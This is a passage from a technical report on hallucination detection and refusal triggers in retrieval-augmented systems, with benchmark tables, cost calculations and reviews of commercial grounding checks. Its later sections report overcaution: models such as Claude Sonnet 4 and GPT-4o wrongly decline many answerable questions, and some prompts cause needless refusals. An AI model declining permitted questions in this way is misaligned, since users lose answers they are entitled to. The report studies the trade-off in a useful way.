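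The next table compares failure rates on three leaderboards. The FaithJudge figures come from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), and the FACTS figures are the share of answers that the judges did not accept.

| Model | Vectara | FaithJudge | FACTS Grounding, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 6.3% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 6.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 11.9% | 54.4% |
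| GPT-5 | Over 10% | – | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | – | 31.0% |

About one in eight of GPT-4.1's answers fail on FaithJudge, and more than half fail on FACTS Grounding. The tests use different documents, tasks and judges, and FACTS Grounding was also designed to reward answers detailed enough to satisfy the user. A company that wants to know how often its own RAG system hallucinates therefore needs to label a sample of that system's answers instead of taking the figure from a leaderboard.

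## What happens when a detector's score decides whether an answer is shown?

A detector's mistakes affect users only when a system acts on its score. A refusal trigger is a rule that withholds an answer when the answer's risk score crosses a threshold. Suppose a library's chatbot drafts the answer "Parking is free," and the detector gives it a risk score of 0.69, above the threshold of 0.5. The chatbot can then tell the user that it found no reliable answer, write a new answer, or pass the question to a librarian.

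Generating a new answer each time the detector rejects one gives a false answer more chances to get through. If the model falsely claims that parking is free in every draft and the detector catches 70% of such answers, the chance that one gets through rises from 30% with a single attempt to 66% with up to three (1 − 0.7³). This assumes the detector judges each draft independently. Its verdicts on near-identical drafts will usually agree, so the true figure is probably between 30% and 66%. Another attempt is more useful if something changes first, such as the retrieved passages.

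### Risk and coverage

Users see only the answers that pass, so two new quantities matter. Coverage is the share of questions that the system still answers, and the error rate among shown answers is the share of those answers that are hallucinated. If π is the share of all drafts that are hallucinated,

coverage = π × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × (1 − false-alarm rate),

error rate among shown answers = π × (1 − recall) / coverage.

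Plotting the pair of values from each threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. For example, suppose a detector ranks ten answers from least to most risky, and the fifth, eighth and tenth are hallucinated.

| Answers shown | Coverage | Hallucinated among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

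Showing fewer answers doesn't always lower the error rate. Showing five answers instead of seven removes two good ones and keeps the one hallucination, so the error rate rises from one in seven to one in five. With a detector that scored answers at random, the error rate would stay at about 30% however many answers the system withheld.

### The cost rule

The curve shows which combinations are available, and the choice between them depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is hallucinated, H the harm of showing a bad answer and C the cost of losing a good one. Showing the answer has an expected cost of p × H, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The system should therefore withhold the answer when

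p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

The threshold for withholding an answer is a 10% chance that it is bad if showing a bad answer does nine times as much harm as withholding a good one, and 50% if the two do equal harm.

A third option is to have a person review the answer. Suppose showing a bad answer costs a company $50, withholding a good one costs $10, and a review costs $4 and always gives the right verdict. If p is the probability that an answer is bad, showing it costs 50p dollars on average, withholding it costs 10 × (1 − p), and reviewing it costs 4. The company should show answers when p is below 8%, withhold them when p is above 60%, and review the rest.

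The rule works only if p is a real probability, and most detector scores are not. A developer first has to label a sample of answers and measure how often those with a given score are hallucinated. The same problem affects a proposal by Sok and colleagues to vary MetaRAG's threshold by topic. A simple classifier would identify the topic, and the system would flag general answers at a score of 0.5 and answers about sensitive subjects, such as pregnancy or refugee rights, at 0.3. The system could then highlight the unsupported claims and require citations. If the problem persisted, it could decline to answer, try again with a stricter prompt or refer the question to a person.

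MetaRAG's scores are averages of penalties. Only if they were probabilities would a threshold of 0.3 mean that a bad answer does about 2.3 times as much harm as a lost good one. Sok and colleagues did not test either threshold for deciding whether to show an answer. A lower threshold would withhold more good answers from people who ask about pregnancy or asylum, and the proposal includes no estimate of how many.

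### One thousand answers

The RAGTruth results of Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of detector matters. The next table uses their published precision and recall to show what would happen to 1,000 answers, 180 of them hallucinated, if the system withheld every flagged answer. The LLM judge in the table is the version with an automatically optimised prompt, and SelfCheckGPT is the version that uses a small GPT-4 model. The percentages come from unrounded counts.

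| Detector | Good answers withheld | Answers shown | Hallucinated among them | Error rate among shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 180 | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 70 | 804 | 54 | 6.7% |
| LLM judge | 166 | 680 | 26 | 3.8% |
| LLM judge, optimised prompt | 291 | 535 | 7 | 1.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 639 | 192 | 11 | 5.8% |

SelfCheckGPT catches more hallucinations than the ordinary judge, but the answers that reach users are more likely to be bad. It withholds so many good answers that the 11 remaining errors make up a larger share of the answers shown.

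Each hallucinated answer shown adds H to the total penalty, and each good answer withheld adds C. The next table shows the total for three values of H, with C set to 1.

| Policy | H = 2 | H = 10 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 360 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 178 | 610 | 2,770 |
| LLM judge | 217 | 425 | 1,462 |
| LLM judge, optimised prompt | 305 | 358 | 624 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 661 | 751 | 1,197 |
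| Withhold everything | 820 | 820 | 820 |

A company whose staff can easily check an answer might set H to 2 and choose the classifier. An operator that gives medical information might set H to 10 or 50 and choose the judge with the optimised prompt. That judge had a lower F1 than the ordinary judge, so an operator who chose detectors by F1 would have rejected it.

Among the classifier, the ordinary judge and SelfCheckGPT, the classifier gives the lowest loss when H is between about 0.6 and 3.4 times C, and the judge gives the lowest loss from there up to about 25 times C. Above that, refusing every question gives a lower loss than using any of the three. With the optimised prompt, this threshold rises to about 79 times C. SelfCheckGPT never gives the lowest loss.

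These comparisons use only one threshold for each detector. A lower threshold might make the classifier competitive at high values of H.

### Combining two detectors

An operator with two detectors can withhold an answer if either one flags it, or only if both do. The first rule misses fewer hallucinations, and the second withholds fewer good answers. How well either rule works depends on whether the detectors make mistakes on the same answers.

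The classifier misses 30.0% of the hallucinated answers and the ordinary judge misses 14.4%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4.3% of the hallucinated answers (0.300 × 0.144), or about 8 of the 180. At the other extreme, the judge would flag everything the classifier flags. The next table gives the results in both cases for the same 1,000 answers.

| Withhold if | Mistakes | Hallucinated answers shown | Good answers withheld |
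|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector flags | Independent | 8 | 221 |
| Either detector flags | Fully overlapping | 26 | 166 |
| Both detectors flag | Independent | 72 | 14 |
| Both detectors flag | Fully overlapping | 54 | 70 |

With full overlap, the "either" rule gives the judge's results and the "both" rule gives the classifier's, so the extra detector adds nothing. Partial overlap also removes much of the benefit. If the two miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and the misses have a correlation of ρ, then

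probability that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

With a correlation of only 0.3, the "either" rule would show about 16 hallucinated answers instead of 8.

Chen and colleagues do not report how often the classifier and the judge failed on the same answers, so the real result could fall anywhere between these extremes. Some overlap is likely, because subtle overstatements are hard for any detector to catch. An operator can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same labelled sample and counting the answers that both get wrong.

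### Checks before the answer

A system can also decide before the model writes anything, by checking whether the retrieved passages are good enough. *Sufficient Context*, a study done largely at Google, defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a false passage can be sufficient. Nobody has to know the right answer either, so the check can run in a live system. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

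Joren argues against refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient, because the models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Sometimes the passages contained one fact the model lacked, and the model supplied the rest from its training. In other cases the model correctly guessed the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Joren's alternative combines two signals:

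1. A smaller model, FLAMe, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. It reads the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and one sufficient chunk is enough.
2. The answering model rates its own confidence. Commercial models gave their two most likely answers with a probability for each. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether the answer was correct.
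3. A logistic regression, a simple formula that weights the two signals, predicts whether the answer will be wrong.
4. The system declines to answer if the prediction crosses a threshold, which the operator sets according to the coverage they want.

Combining confidence with the sufficiency label raised the share of correct answers for most models and question sets, compared with using confidence alone at the same coverage. On HotpotQA, the gain was more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage, and more than 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest thresholds. On Musique, a harder set of multi-step questions, Gemma's results did not change because the label's weight in the regression was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so low confidence already predicted most of its errors.

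Reading the passages in chunks may have limited the gains, because when the evidence is split between two chunks, neither is sufficient alone. FLAMe's label was right in 88% of the 115 test cases, compared with 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, put the trigger inside the search tool. An ordinary search tool always returns its best matches, even when nothing in the collection answers the question. Theirs can instead return a short message that it found no reliable results. They ran each question twice on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with all the passages and once without those that contained the answer. This shows, without human labelling, whether each refusal was justified.

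For three of the triggers, the researchers limited false refusals by setting each threshold so that the system would refuse at most 5% or 10% of the answerable questions in a separate calibration set. The next table gives the results when Qwen3-8B wrote the searches. The first figure in each cell is for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the second is for HotpotQA.

| Trigger | Budget | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
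|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of the search engine's scores | 5% | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% |
| Model that rates each passage's relevance | 5% | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% |
| The same model, lower standard for refusing | 10% | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% |
| LLM judge that discards weak passages | None | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% |

Raising the budget from 5% to 10% increased the share of unanswerable questions refused from 26% to 46% on Natural Questions. But even the LLM judge let 39% of the unanswerable questions through, and it refused more than a quarter of the questions that the collection could answer. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the detector is the weak point for models that follow the message. Some models ignore the message and answer from memory.

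A false refusal before the model answers can do less harm than one afterward, because the model may search again with different words. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the searches, the LLM judge falsely refused at least once on 52% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, but correct answers fell only from 54.0% to 45.3%.

The trigger of this kind that needs the least computation measures the distance between the question and the nearest passage. *EverydayGPT* (Nahal, 2026), a small student project, describes a system that refused to answer if that distance was above 1.5. The system refused "Define cross-entropy" (1.52), which was within its subject, but accepted a question about who invented backpropagation (1.48) even though the nearest passage was unrelated. Distance measures whether a passage is about a similar subject, which is weaker evidence than whether it contains the answer.

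### Setting the threshold on held-out answers

A threshold chosen on the same answers used for the final test will look better than it is. The usual remedy is to choose it on a separate labelled set and then leave it unchanged. Conformal methods use such a calibration set to give a guarantee that holds for any detector, however its scores are distributed.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled hallucinated answers and wants to miss at most 10% of future ones. The developer sorts the 99 by risk score, sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, and flags every answer that scores at least that much. If the next hallucinated answer comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 10 in 100. For n hallucinated answers and a permitted miss rate of α,

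threshold = the k-th lowest score, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down.

Applying the same procedure to good answers, but counting from the top of the ranking, limits the false-alarm rate instead. One threshold usually can't meet strict limits on both false alarms and missed hallucinations.

The guarantee does not make a weak detector useful. Any detector can catch 90% of hallucinations if it flags nearly everything, and in the 1,000-answer example SelfCheckGPT caught 94% of them but also flagged 639 good answers. The guarantee is also an average over all questions and possible calibration sets, so a system could satisfy it while missing 2% of the hallucinations about opening hours and 40% of those about membership rules.

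It also does not directly limit the error rate among shown answers, which depends on how common hallucinations are as well. If hallucinations rose from 18% to 50% of the drafts in the 1,000-answer example, 25% of the answers shown would be bad instead of 6.7%, even though the classifier's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. An operator who wants to limit this error rate has to label answers that the system would show. If 300 such answers contain no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This calculation assumes that the threshold was fixed in advance, and choosing the best of many thresholds on the same 300 answers would need a stricter one.

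The guarantee depends on future answers coming from the same source as the calibration answers. A threshold set on questions about a library's opening hours carries no guarantee for questions about tenancy law, where the passages are longer and the errors subtler. A new answer-writing model, new documents, or a change in what users ask can also break the guarantee.

Chandradevan and colleagues set every threshold using searches written by Qwen3-8B. With that model, the trigger based on search scores stayed fairly close to its 5% budget. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same questions and documents, it wrongly refused at least once on 14% of the answerable questions in Natural Questions and 12% of those in HotpotQA.

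One likely reason is that Haiku searches more often. On the unanswerable questions without refusals, it averaged 4.1 and 6.4 searches on the two sets, while Qwen3-8B averaged 1.2 and 1.4. Each search is another opportunity for a false refusal. If a trigger wrongly refuses on 3% of searches and its errors are independent, a question that takes five searches has a 14% chance of at least one false refusal (1 − 0.97⁵). Chandradevan and colleagues recommend calibrating the trigger for each model and monitoring false refusals after launch.

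### A company's test on RAGTruth

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) followed the held-out procedure on RAGTruth in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. They have an interest in the result because they work for FlowX.AI, whose software includes the kind of check they tested. They tested a simplified reimplementation, released its code, and reported results that do not favour their design.

One check looks for an answer's details in the source text, using exact and approximate matching, and tests whether the numbers add up. In one example, a document gives a total of €1,234.56. The correct figure scores 1.00 because it appears in the document, next to the right label, in a valid format and within a plausible range. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, only the format and range conditions hold, and the score falls to 0.30.

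The detector threshold with the highest F1 on 15,090 training answers had 84% recall and 42% precision on 2,700 test answers, 34.9% of which were hallucinated. A system that withheld every answer flagged at this threshold would withhold about 71% of all answers, including 64% of those without hallucinations, and 19% of the answers it showed would still be hallucinated. A high F1 is therefore a poor guide to whether people would want to use the system.

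On RAGTruth's business descriptions, the check's F1 was 0.776, about the same as it would get by flagging every answer. The published precision and recall imply that about 64% of those answers are hallucinated, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.78. The check would withhold about 843 of the 900 descriptions, and about half of the remaining 57 would contain a hallucination. Its AUROC of 0.667 shows that the scores hold some information, but the F1 does not support Răduță and colleagues' description of the check as strong on these answers.

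The paper also gives points on the risk-coverage curve for all three RAGTruth tasks combined. The last column shows what a perfect detector would achieve.

| Coverage | FlowX check | Exact matching only | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34.9% | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 80% | 32.6% | 32.8% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 24.0% | 25.0% | 0% |

Withholding the riskiest fifth of the answers lowered the error rate by only about two percentage points. An LLM judge ranked the answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 0.640 for the matching check.

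Averaging the judge's score with the matching score lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.841 with one judge and 0.837 with the other. Răduță and colleagues conclude that a plain average is the wrong way to combine the two scores, and suggest learning the weights or withholding an answer if either check flags it. In the same test, average precision, which gives more weight to the answers ranked as riskiest, rose by 0.011 with both judges, so the matching check may add a little information about those answers.

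The paper argues more broadly that when a system has several layers of checks, the share of hallucinated answers that gets past all of them is only the product of the layers' miss rates. This holds only if the layers miss answers independently. The researchers did not test the full set of layers, and they acknowledge that an LLM judge can share the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. Their calibration and test answers also came from the same six models and three tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the threshold would work in a new domain.

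### Commercial grounding checks

The three largest cloud providers sell groundedness checks that a developer can use to trigger refusals. The checks differ in how much of the decision to refuse they automate, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* and Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
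|---|---|---|---|
| Result | One score for grounding and one for relevance | Support score from 0 to 1, with citations | Grounded or ungrounded |
| Threshold | 0 to 0.99, with 0.7 suggested for some uses | 0.6 by default, for citations | No adjustable threshold described |
| Action | Block the answer, or only report the result | Left to the developer | Report, block or rewrite |
| Stated limits | 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 of question and 5,000 of answer | 200 source texts of up to 10,000 characters each, and answers of up to 4,096 tokens | Optimised for English only |

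Amazon's check comes closest to a complete refusal trigger. If either the grounding score or the relevance score is below its threshold, the check blocks the answer and shows the developer's message instead. The relevance score catches answers that are faithful to the source but don't address the question, such as "The capital of UK is London" in reply to a question about Japan. If the system streams the answer, the user may see an irrelevant answer in full before the check marks it.

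Bedrock offers the check in two tiers. The Classic tier, which is the default, lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing, and AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for those uses. The same answer can receive different scores in the two tiers, so AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds on their own data after switching. A developer can switch by accident, because updating the settings without specifying a tier returns the check to Classic.

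Google's support score approximates the share of an answer's claims that the source texts support, counting each sentence as one claim. In an example from Google Cloud, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* in one sentence, then gives its stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet in the next. The whole second sentence counts as unsupported because half of it is wrong, and the answer scores 0.54. One such error in a ten-sentence answer might leave the score near 0.9. A developer who wants to withhold any answer with an unsupported claim should therefore use the optional score for each claim. The default citation threshold of 0.6 sets how strong the evidence must be for a citation, and was not designed as a general standard for refusing to answer.

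Microsoft's check has a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower one that also explains it. The developer also sets the check for medical or general text, and for summaries or answers to questions. According to Microsoft's *content filter annotations*, the verdict can be used in its Azure OpenAI service either to mark where the ungrounded text is or to block the answer.

A further option, still in preview, rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. If the source gives a patient's name as Jane and the summary gives it as Kevin, the check changes Kevin to Jane. This keeps an answer that a refusal trigger would block, but it relies entirely on the source. If a library's outdated page gives 6 pm, the rewrite could change a correct "5 pm" to "6 pm".

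None of these documents gives a recall or false-alarm rate, so a customer can't apply the cost rule without labelling some answers first. The test set should include long answers, in case a check fails on them without an error message. In *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, J C (2025) reported that Azure's check flagged a text of 750 characters but not one of 751, although the documented limit was 7,500. With this fault, a system that shows every answer that isn't flagged would have displayed all longer answers unchecked. This is one user's report about a preview version, and the fault may no longer exist.

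## Can a model be relied on to refuse when the evidence is missing or wrong?

The simplest way to get a model to refuse is to add a line to the prompt telling it to decline if the passages do not contain the answer. The model then decides as it writes, without a separate detector. This is a self-reflective check that produces a refusal instead of a score. It needs no extra model calls, but it gives the operator no threshold to adjust, and it works only if the model recognises what is wrong with its evidence.

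### Missing and misleading passages

Setiawan tested whether small models recognise when passages lack the answer and when they contain a false answer. The test uses 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and changes only the five passages given with each question.

| Version | The five passages | The model should |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All contain evidence, with repeats where necessary | Answer |
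| Degraded | Three contain evidence, two are related but lack the answer | Answer |
| Missing | All are related but lack the answer | Decline |
| Misleading | One supports a wrong answer, four are related but lack the answer | Decline |

For the misleading version, software replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one, usually of the same type. In one passage, it changed the singer of a song from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The comparison between missing and misleading evidence uses only the 532 of the 1,000 questions for which a clean replacement was possible.

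Three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) answered questions under five policies. The first gave no guidance on declining to answer. The second told the model to decline if the passages did not contain enough information, and the third also told it to reason about this first. The last two compared the passages with the model's memory. The table shows the share of questions answered, averaged over the models and question sets.

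| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to decline | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Memory comparison | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Memory comparison with entailment | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

With the instruction to decline, no model answered more than 1% of the questions with missing evidence on either dataset. With misleading evidence, models answered between 14% of the questions (Phi on HotpotQA) and 74% (Llama on Natural Questions). Of all the answers to questions with misleading evidence under this instruction, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

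The models had arguably followed their instructions, which were to answer only from the passages and to decline if these lacked enough information. A passage that names Anne Archer does contain an answer. As Setiawan points out, such a prompt tests whether the evidence is sufficient, not whether it is correct. Reasoning first has the same limitation, which would explain why it helped so little.

A groundedness classifier would not solve the problem either, because the altered passage supports the planted error. The published percentages imply about 582 answers to misleading questions under the instruction to decline. About 365 of these answers repeat the planted error. About 20 are correct, but even a perfect classifier would flag them because the passage contradicts them. The classifier could help only with the remaining 197 or so, which are wrong in other ways.

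The instruction also caused refusals when the evidence was good. It turned 378 answers to supportive questions into refusals, and 173 of those answers had been correct.

All three models declined misleading questions more often on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one name can break the chain of facts in a multi-step question, which makes the alteration easier to notice. Some replacements were also absurd, such as a brewery in place of the Dutch Empire. In a check of 200 altered passages, 13% were this badly broken, but excluding them slightly raised the share of misleading questions that the models answered.

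The misleading version is a hard case because no other passage contradicts the false one, whereas a real collection might also contain a correct page. Setiawan did not test large commercial models, so the rates may not apply to them.

### Comparing the answer with the model's memory

If the passages may be false, a system needs some other source to compare them with. Setiawan's fourth policy uses the model's own memory:

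1. The model answers from the passages, with the instruction to decline if they are insufficient. If it declines, the process ends.
2. It answers the same question without any passages and states its confidence.
3. If it declines this time, or its confidence is below 50%, the system keeps the answer from the passages.
4. Otherwise, the system compares the wording of the two answers. It keeps the answer from the passages if they largely match and declines if they do not.

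This lowered the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also withheld half of the correct answers the models had given from supportive passages. The models' memory was right for only 12% of the 532 questions, although their average stated confidence when they answered from memory was 91%. Retrieval is meant to supply facts the model does not know, so when its memory disagrees with a retrieved passage, the memory is often wrong. For example, a model that remembers a library's old closing time would reject a passage that gives the new one.

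The check has no effect when the model declines to answer from memory. Phi declined on 95% of the HotpotQA questions, and its answer rate on the misleading ones fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

The fifth policy uses an entailment model instead of comparing wording. It turns the remembered answer into a statement and declines only if a passage contradicts that statement. This withheld 31% of the correct answers, compared with 50% when comparing wording, and let through about as many misleading questions.

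A check for contradictions between the model's memory and the altered passage fails when both give the same wrong answer. With Llama on Natural Questions, the check let through 15 answers to misleading questions. Ten of them repeated the planted error, and none was correct.

Setiawan also ran this check for Llama on Natural Questions using the true answer instead of the remembered one. With supportive passages, the check withheld 1.1% of correct answers, down from 30.5%, while the share of misleading questions answered stayed near 7%. So the unreliable memory caused most of the unnecessary refusals on supportive passages. With degraded passages, the check still withheld 58% of correct answers, possibly because the entailment model mistook related passages for contradictions. A working system has no list of true answers, so it would need an independent source, such as a second search of different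 documents.

### Flaws that are visible in the passages

Some faulty evidence is easier to recognise, because the passages contradict one another. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to decline with an outside gate on such cases. The gate combines three measures, each from 0 to 1:

support deficit = 1 − (agreement + stability + coverage) / 3.

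Agreement is the share of three sampled answers that match the majority. Stability is how little the answer changes when the question is reworded. Coverage is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the passages. The gate blocks an answer if the deficit is above 0.55.

When two sources conflicted, the gate let through seven of ten answers each from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. As with other stable errors, sampling could not expose the problem, because the models picked one source and followed it consistently. Agreement was therefore at least 0.67, stability at least 0.46 and coverage at least 0.26. Even those minimum values give a deficit of 0.54, just under the threshold.

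With the instruction alone, both models caught all ten conflicts, but each also declined one of ten answerable questions. Hintsanen recommends combining the instruction with the gate, though for these two models the combination had the same overall results on the 50 test questions as the instruction alone. With the older GPT-3.5, the combination reduced the error rate from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question.

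The gate was more useful for GPT-3.5 in a second test, which used 100 questions and no passages. The instruction made GPT-3.5 decline 62 of the questions, while the gate blocked all 100. An outside check may therefore matter most for a model that follows instructions poorly.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on a wider range of flaws. It started with 200 answerable questions and used language models to introduce one of six problems into the question or its passages.

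| Type of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The text never names the chief executive |
| False premise | The question is about a "Mars division" that does not exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question is about a city's average income, but the text gives two salaries |
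| Opinion | The question is which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes |

The changes follow 176 written instructions at three levels of severity. A model should still answer at the lowest level and decline at the other two. A changed question entered the benchmark only if every model that checked it approved it. The benchmark has 1,600 questions with a single document and 1,506 with several. A human expert reviewed samples from both sets and accepted 93% of the single-document questions and 88% of the multi-document ones.

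Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with single documents, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models declined, because a refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right type of flaw, and models often labelled other flaws as missing information. A refusal with the wrong label may be good enough for a user who needs protection from a false answer.

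With single documents, GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it named the right flaw in just 54.1% of cases. It also wrongly declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. Those questions contained a mild flaw that shouldn't stop a competent model from answering, so the rate for ordinary questions may be lower.

RefusalBench's prompt may also have encouraged refusals. It tells models to use only the supplied context, and *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found in its own test that this instruction made models decline many answerable questions.

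### Refusing too often

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured unnecessary refusals on questions without deliberate flaws. They wrote 54 answerable questions about fictional companies, products and people, so that a model could not rely on its memory. The benchmark also has 60 unanswerable questions. For 54 of these, they removed the passages with the evidence, and the other six had contradictory or incomplete passages. Each model answered every question in Japanese and in English. The table gives averages over both languages for some of the 15 models.

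| Model | Correct on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 90.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Caution explains only part of the difference between models. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly declined more often than GPT-5 and also answered more questions it should have declined, so it was worse at telling which questions to answer.

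If 10% of 1,000 questions lacked evidence, these rates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would wrongly answer about four of them, compared with eight for GPT-5, but would decline about 175 more answerable questions. Under the cost rule from the previous section, a bad answer would have to do more than 40 times as much harm as a lost good one to justify choosing Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5.

This estimate is rough because the test is small. The two models differed on only five of 120 attempts at unanswerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrongly declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions in English but eight of the same questions in Japanese, so its refusals depended on more than the available evidence.

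Some of the unnecessary refusals came from how the system prepared its documents. When software had split a large table into pieces and shuffled them, models often declined to answer, even though all the data were present and Itai and colleagues had repeated the column headings in every piece. They recommend restoring the order of the pieces, which would help a RAG system without changing the model or the prompt.

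The documents may also cover only part of a question. For example, a user may ask when the library closes and what parking costs, but the documents give only the closing time. Declining the whole question would be over-refusal, and answering both parts could produce a hallucination. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines such partly covered questions, which earlier tests miss because they score one answer per question.

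### Newer models and commercial products

These tests mostly cover models from 2024 and 2025. The newest in RefusalBench are from the Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 generation, and the newest in LIT-RAGBench is GPT-5 from August 2025. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in October 2026, including some from the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They found no significant link between a model's release date or size and how often it correctly responded that it didn't have the answer. Larger models did answer more of the answerable questions correctly.

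Thakur and colleagues used 300 unanswerable questions about Minecraft features that the game's online encyclopedia did not document until after March 2025. The retrieval system could search only older pages. Models could also answer from their training, so the researchers checked whether any had already learned the new facts.

One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 correctly answered that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and so provided zero points. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as an error, because old documents cannot show that something still does not exist. If they counted denials as refusals, the finding about release dates would change.

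Compared with no search, a single search raised the rate of correct refusals in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Letting the model judge the retrieved passages and search up to twice more lowered the rate in 30 of the 40, compared with a single search. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. The extra text may partly explain the drop in refusals, since retrieving ten passages instead of five also made models less likely to decline.

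Refusals also vary widely between commercial RAG products. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three products on 1,000 factual questions, using the same 1,000 web documents for each product, one per question. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. Each product received every question three times, so each had 54 chances to answer without support.

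| Product | Model | Answered without support | Declined, all questions | Correct, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 86.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 3.3% | 94.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% | 0.2% | 96.8% |

All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells the product with the lowest rate of unsupported answers. They disclose this and have published their logs and code. On their overall score, which subtracts four points for a wrong or unsupported answer, OpenAI's product ranks first of the three and CustomGPT.ai's ranks last.

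The difference between the first two products, three questions versus four out of 18, is not meaningful. The difference between Google's product and the others is much too large to be chance. But the researchers had not planned this part of the test. They noticed the 18 gaps while checking the documents and decided to keep them.

The prompts also differed. The researchers told OpenAI's and Google's products to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but did not give that instruction to their own product, CustomGPT.ai's. This should have put their product at a disadvantage. Google's product answered 53 of 54 times despite the instruction.

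Of those 53 answers, 33 were correct, so the model was often drawing on accurate knowledge from its training. Those correct answers would raise its score on an ordinary accuracy test. Although do Rosario and colleagues did not test this, they expect the same behaviour to produce false answers about private documents, which the model could not have learned.

CustomGPT.ai's low rate also had a drawback, because its product declined about 10% of the questions whose documents contained the answer. In 89% of those refusals, it returned no citations, which suggests that the search had found nothing useful. Better retrieval might therefore recover many of these answers without making the model less cautious.

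### Training a model to refuse

A developer who can change the model can also train it on questions with insufficient evidence. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) did this for a banking model. In 17,795 examples, or 22% of the training data, the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer, and the model had to reply that it did not know.

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some questions come with the necessary passages, and others have those passages removed. The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient. The reward builds up in stages.

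| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong decision about the evidence | 0.5 |
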